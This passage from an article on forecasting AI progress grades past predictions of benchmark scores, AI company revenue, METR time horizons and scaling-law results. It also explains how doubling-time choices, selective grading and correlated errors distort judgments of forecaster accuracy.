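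| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9x | 6.5x |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2x | 1.4x |

The forecasts were good for the benchmarks and less accurate for other events. They were closer to the outcome than a forecast of "no change" on everything except public concern. Comparing scores by ratio makes errors look small when the scores are near 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected models to fail 12% of the problems, and the models failed 19.1%, or 1.6 times as many.

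The revenue forecast was too low because the survey's starting value was out of date and because revenue grew faster than forecasters expected. The starting value of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters started from $4.7 billion, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion. The old data made the forecast 1.36x too low and the growth rate made it another 1.40x too low, for a combined error of 1.9x. Better data would therefore have removed about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. Half the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group still underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow.

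The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was very accurate, partly through luck. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the final score came from Epoch AI's tests, where o3 had scored only about 19%. Models therefore improved by about 22 points on Epoch AI's scale, while the forecast of 40% implied a rise of 16 from OpenAI's score. The median forecast also combined people who answered before o3's release, who were about 30% too low, with people who answered afterward, who were about 10% too high.

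Forecasters could also give 80% intervals. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal of 80%. But the share ranged from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. The roughly 900 intervals also covered only seven outcomes, so the overall figure is weaker evidence of good calibration than it would be if each interval were for a separate outcome. If revenue had grown threefold, for example, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the outcome, even though the forecasters would have been no better at judging uncertainty.

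### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In late 2025, the median expert it surveyed predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.4 or more, and AI reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

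The benchmark is very small, though. GPT-5.2's 33% was 5 of 15 problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the forecast of 14% would be about two. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and had together solved three different problems. If we treat the 15 problems as a random sample, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's accuracy on similar problems runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts may therefore have been much closer about the underlying ability than about the score. They were still clearly wrong on the question as asked, because FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later problems. Counting the best score on any of several small sets makes a high result by luck more likely, and a good forecaster would have allowed for that.

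In April and May 2026, FRI asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

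It is too early to call this an error. If no model with a longer measured horizon appears by December, the experts will have been off by a factor of only 1.1. But if the horizon doubles every 196 days, METR's average since 2019, it will reach about 7 hours by then, twice the experts' median. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 12 hours. METR calculated the 196-day figure for the 50% horizon, so it is only a rough guide here. The outcome also depends on whether METR can still measure the best models with its current tasks.

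FRI's longest record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On four AI questions that have resolved, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The outcome they least expected was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

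The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they had no general tendency to underestimate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a "no change" prediction or an extension of the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend extension either. FRI explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple rules predict well. The forecasters may still have been more accurate than these rules on questions where trends broke, but the overall scores don't show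 this.

### Small differences in a growth rate

A trend may be a hard rival to beat, but its forecasts depend heavily on the period used to measure it. In January METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. If a quantity keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

growth = 2^(days elapsed / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A 5-hour horizon after one year |
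|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17x | 295x | 86 hours |
| 4 months | 8x | 64x | 40 hours |
| 5.5 months | 4.5x | 21x | 23 hours |
| 196 days | 3.6x | 13x | 18 hours |

The first and last doubling times differ by a factor of 2.2. The forecasts based on them differ by a factor of about 1.5 after three months, which is within the uncertainty of METR's measurements, and by a factor of 22 after two years. A forecast can therefore fit the early data well and still be badly wrong later.

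When Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made her forecasts in early 2026, the best 50% horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also shortened one forecaster's estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and another's to 4.5. The first revision triples the growth expected over two years.

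Newer models also exceeded the trend that UK AISI had fitted to AI systems' performance on cyber tasks. This could mean that progress has sped up, or that a few models have jumped ahead of an unchanged trend. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, and it usually takes results from several more models to tell which is right.

The AI Futures Project uses surveys of Anthropic's staff to forecast automated coding. Between two surveys seven months apart, the reported speed-up from AI rose from 1.25x to 4x. The gain over working without AI therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The two surveys also don't measure quite the same thing, because the 1.25x figure is the median answer of selected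 heavy users and the 4x figure is a geometric mean.

The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast extends the gain until AI speeds up coding about 20-fold, the level at which it expects a company to prefer AI to its human programmers:

months needed = doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1) / (current speed-up − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that the current speed-up is 2x and the doubling time is 5 months, which gives a forecast of 21 months. Using the 4x estimate from Anthropic's staff instead gives 13 months, and using 1.2x, the top of the range he takes from METR's second trial, gives 33. The choice of speed-up estimate can therefore change the forecast by 20 months, even if the trend holds.

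An error in one growth rate can also spoil an otherwise good forecast. In an earlier forecast of when AI would transform the world, Cotra estimated spending on AI and the price of computing power fairly well. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, training would become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% growth and 243 times as efficient at 200%, so this error alone would make the predicted efficiency 65 times too low. Her figure came mostly from one study of an easy image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

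Growth can differ just as much between kinds of task. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected time horizons on easy-to-check programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* now puts the ratio at about 20, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 5. On typical tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Applying METR's figure to programming in general could therefore give an estimate that is far too low or somewhat too high, depending on the work.

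### Predicting a model's results from smaller models

Developers also forecast the results of a single training run. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the large model they plan to build. This works best for the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) used the curve

loss = a · C^b + c

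where C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss closely.

Task scores are harder to predict. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on groups of programming problems, and its forecasts were accurate for most groups but too high for the easiest one. On another task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published results and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern.

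Task scores are harder to forecast than training loss, partly because errors compound over a task's steps, as they do in a risk model of an attack. A model that must get all 20 steps of a task right, and succeeds at each step 95% of the time, completes 36% of such tasks. At 93% per step it completes 23%, and at 97% it completes 54%. A developer who predicts the success rate per step to within two percentage points can therefore still be off by 18 points on the score. An accurate forecast of the loss is good evidence that a training run will go as planned, but much weaker evidence about what the finished model will be able to do.

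### Which forecasts get graded

Published records cover only the questions that somebody has been able to resolve. In FRI's tournament, that was 38 of 172 questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports 69 of 111 for an older set of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Selection matters most for questions about when something will happen. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of happening by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030. By 2026 about 20 have happened, all years before her median date. Anyone who graded only those 20 would conclude that her forecasts were far too late, even though they were calibrated. The Mathematical Olympiad question is of this kind, since forecasters had to predict the year of AI's first gold medal. The low probabilities they gave to such an early date are evidence of an error, but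 the comparison would be fairer if it included milestones that have not happened yet.

Questions about the best result by a certain date have a similar bias if people grade them early. A record can only rise, so before the deadline graders can find that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. For example, FRI can already call the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast an underestimate, but no one can identify an overestimate for 2026 until the year ends.

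Sometimes the thing being predicted changes before the deadline. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from AI persuasion, but OpenAI then removed the category, so the question had no answer. A major update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages. The final RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks and leaves out two newer models that might have done better. Such changes can be as large as the errors people want to measure, as when METR revised its 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecast should therefore name the benchmark version, and evaluators should keep that version available until the forecast resolves.

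### When several misses are really one

The four AI outcomes in FRI's tournament are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than they first appear, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. The superforecasters gave them probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of these numbers, about 1 in 32,000. But if the other three were certain to happen whenever AI won Olympiad gold by 2025, the chance of all four would be the 2.3% given to the gold, or 1 in 43. That is still a poor result for the superforecasters, but they could have been surprised once, by the speed of progress, without being bad at forecasting in general.

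Statisticians express this with an effective number of observations. If n forecasts have errors of similar size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, they reveal the average bias about as precisely as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 to only 1.8. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts about AI in games, video, mathematics and other areas. Half are for tasks that the author gave an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year, and half for harder tasks with a 20% chance. The spread of subjects helps, but if AI in general improves faster than the author expected, most of the ten results will shift in the same direction.

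Errors are less correlated across different kinds of quantity. On the Metaculus questions, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. Forecasts in the 2025 survey were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. A record that covers several kinds of quantity is more informative than a longer list of benchmarks, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out in a single average.

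Agreement between forecasts can be misleading for the same reason. The AI Futures Project now uses three methods to predict when coding will be automated, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue. Its forecasters took some encouragement from the similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. One forecaster had seen the results of a simplified version before he set his inputs. If all three methods assume that recent growth will continue, a slowdown would make them all wrong.

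Short-term accuracy also hasn't helped settle disagreements about the long term. In FRI's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so their records so far give little reason to prefer the higher estimates or the lower ones.
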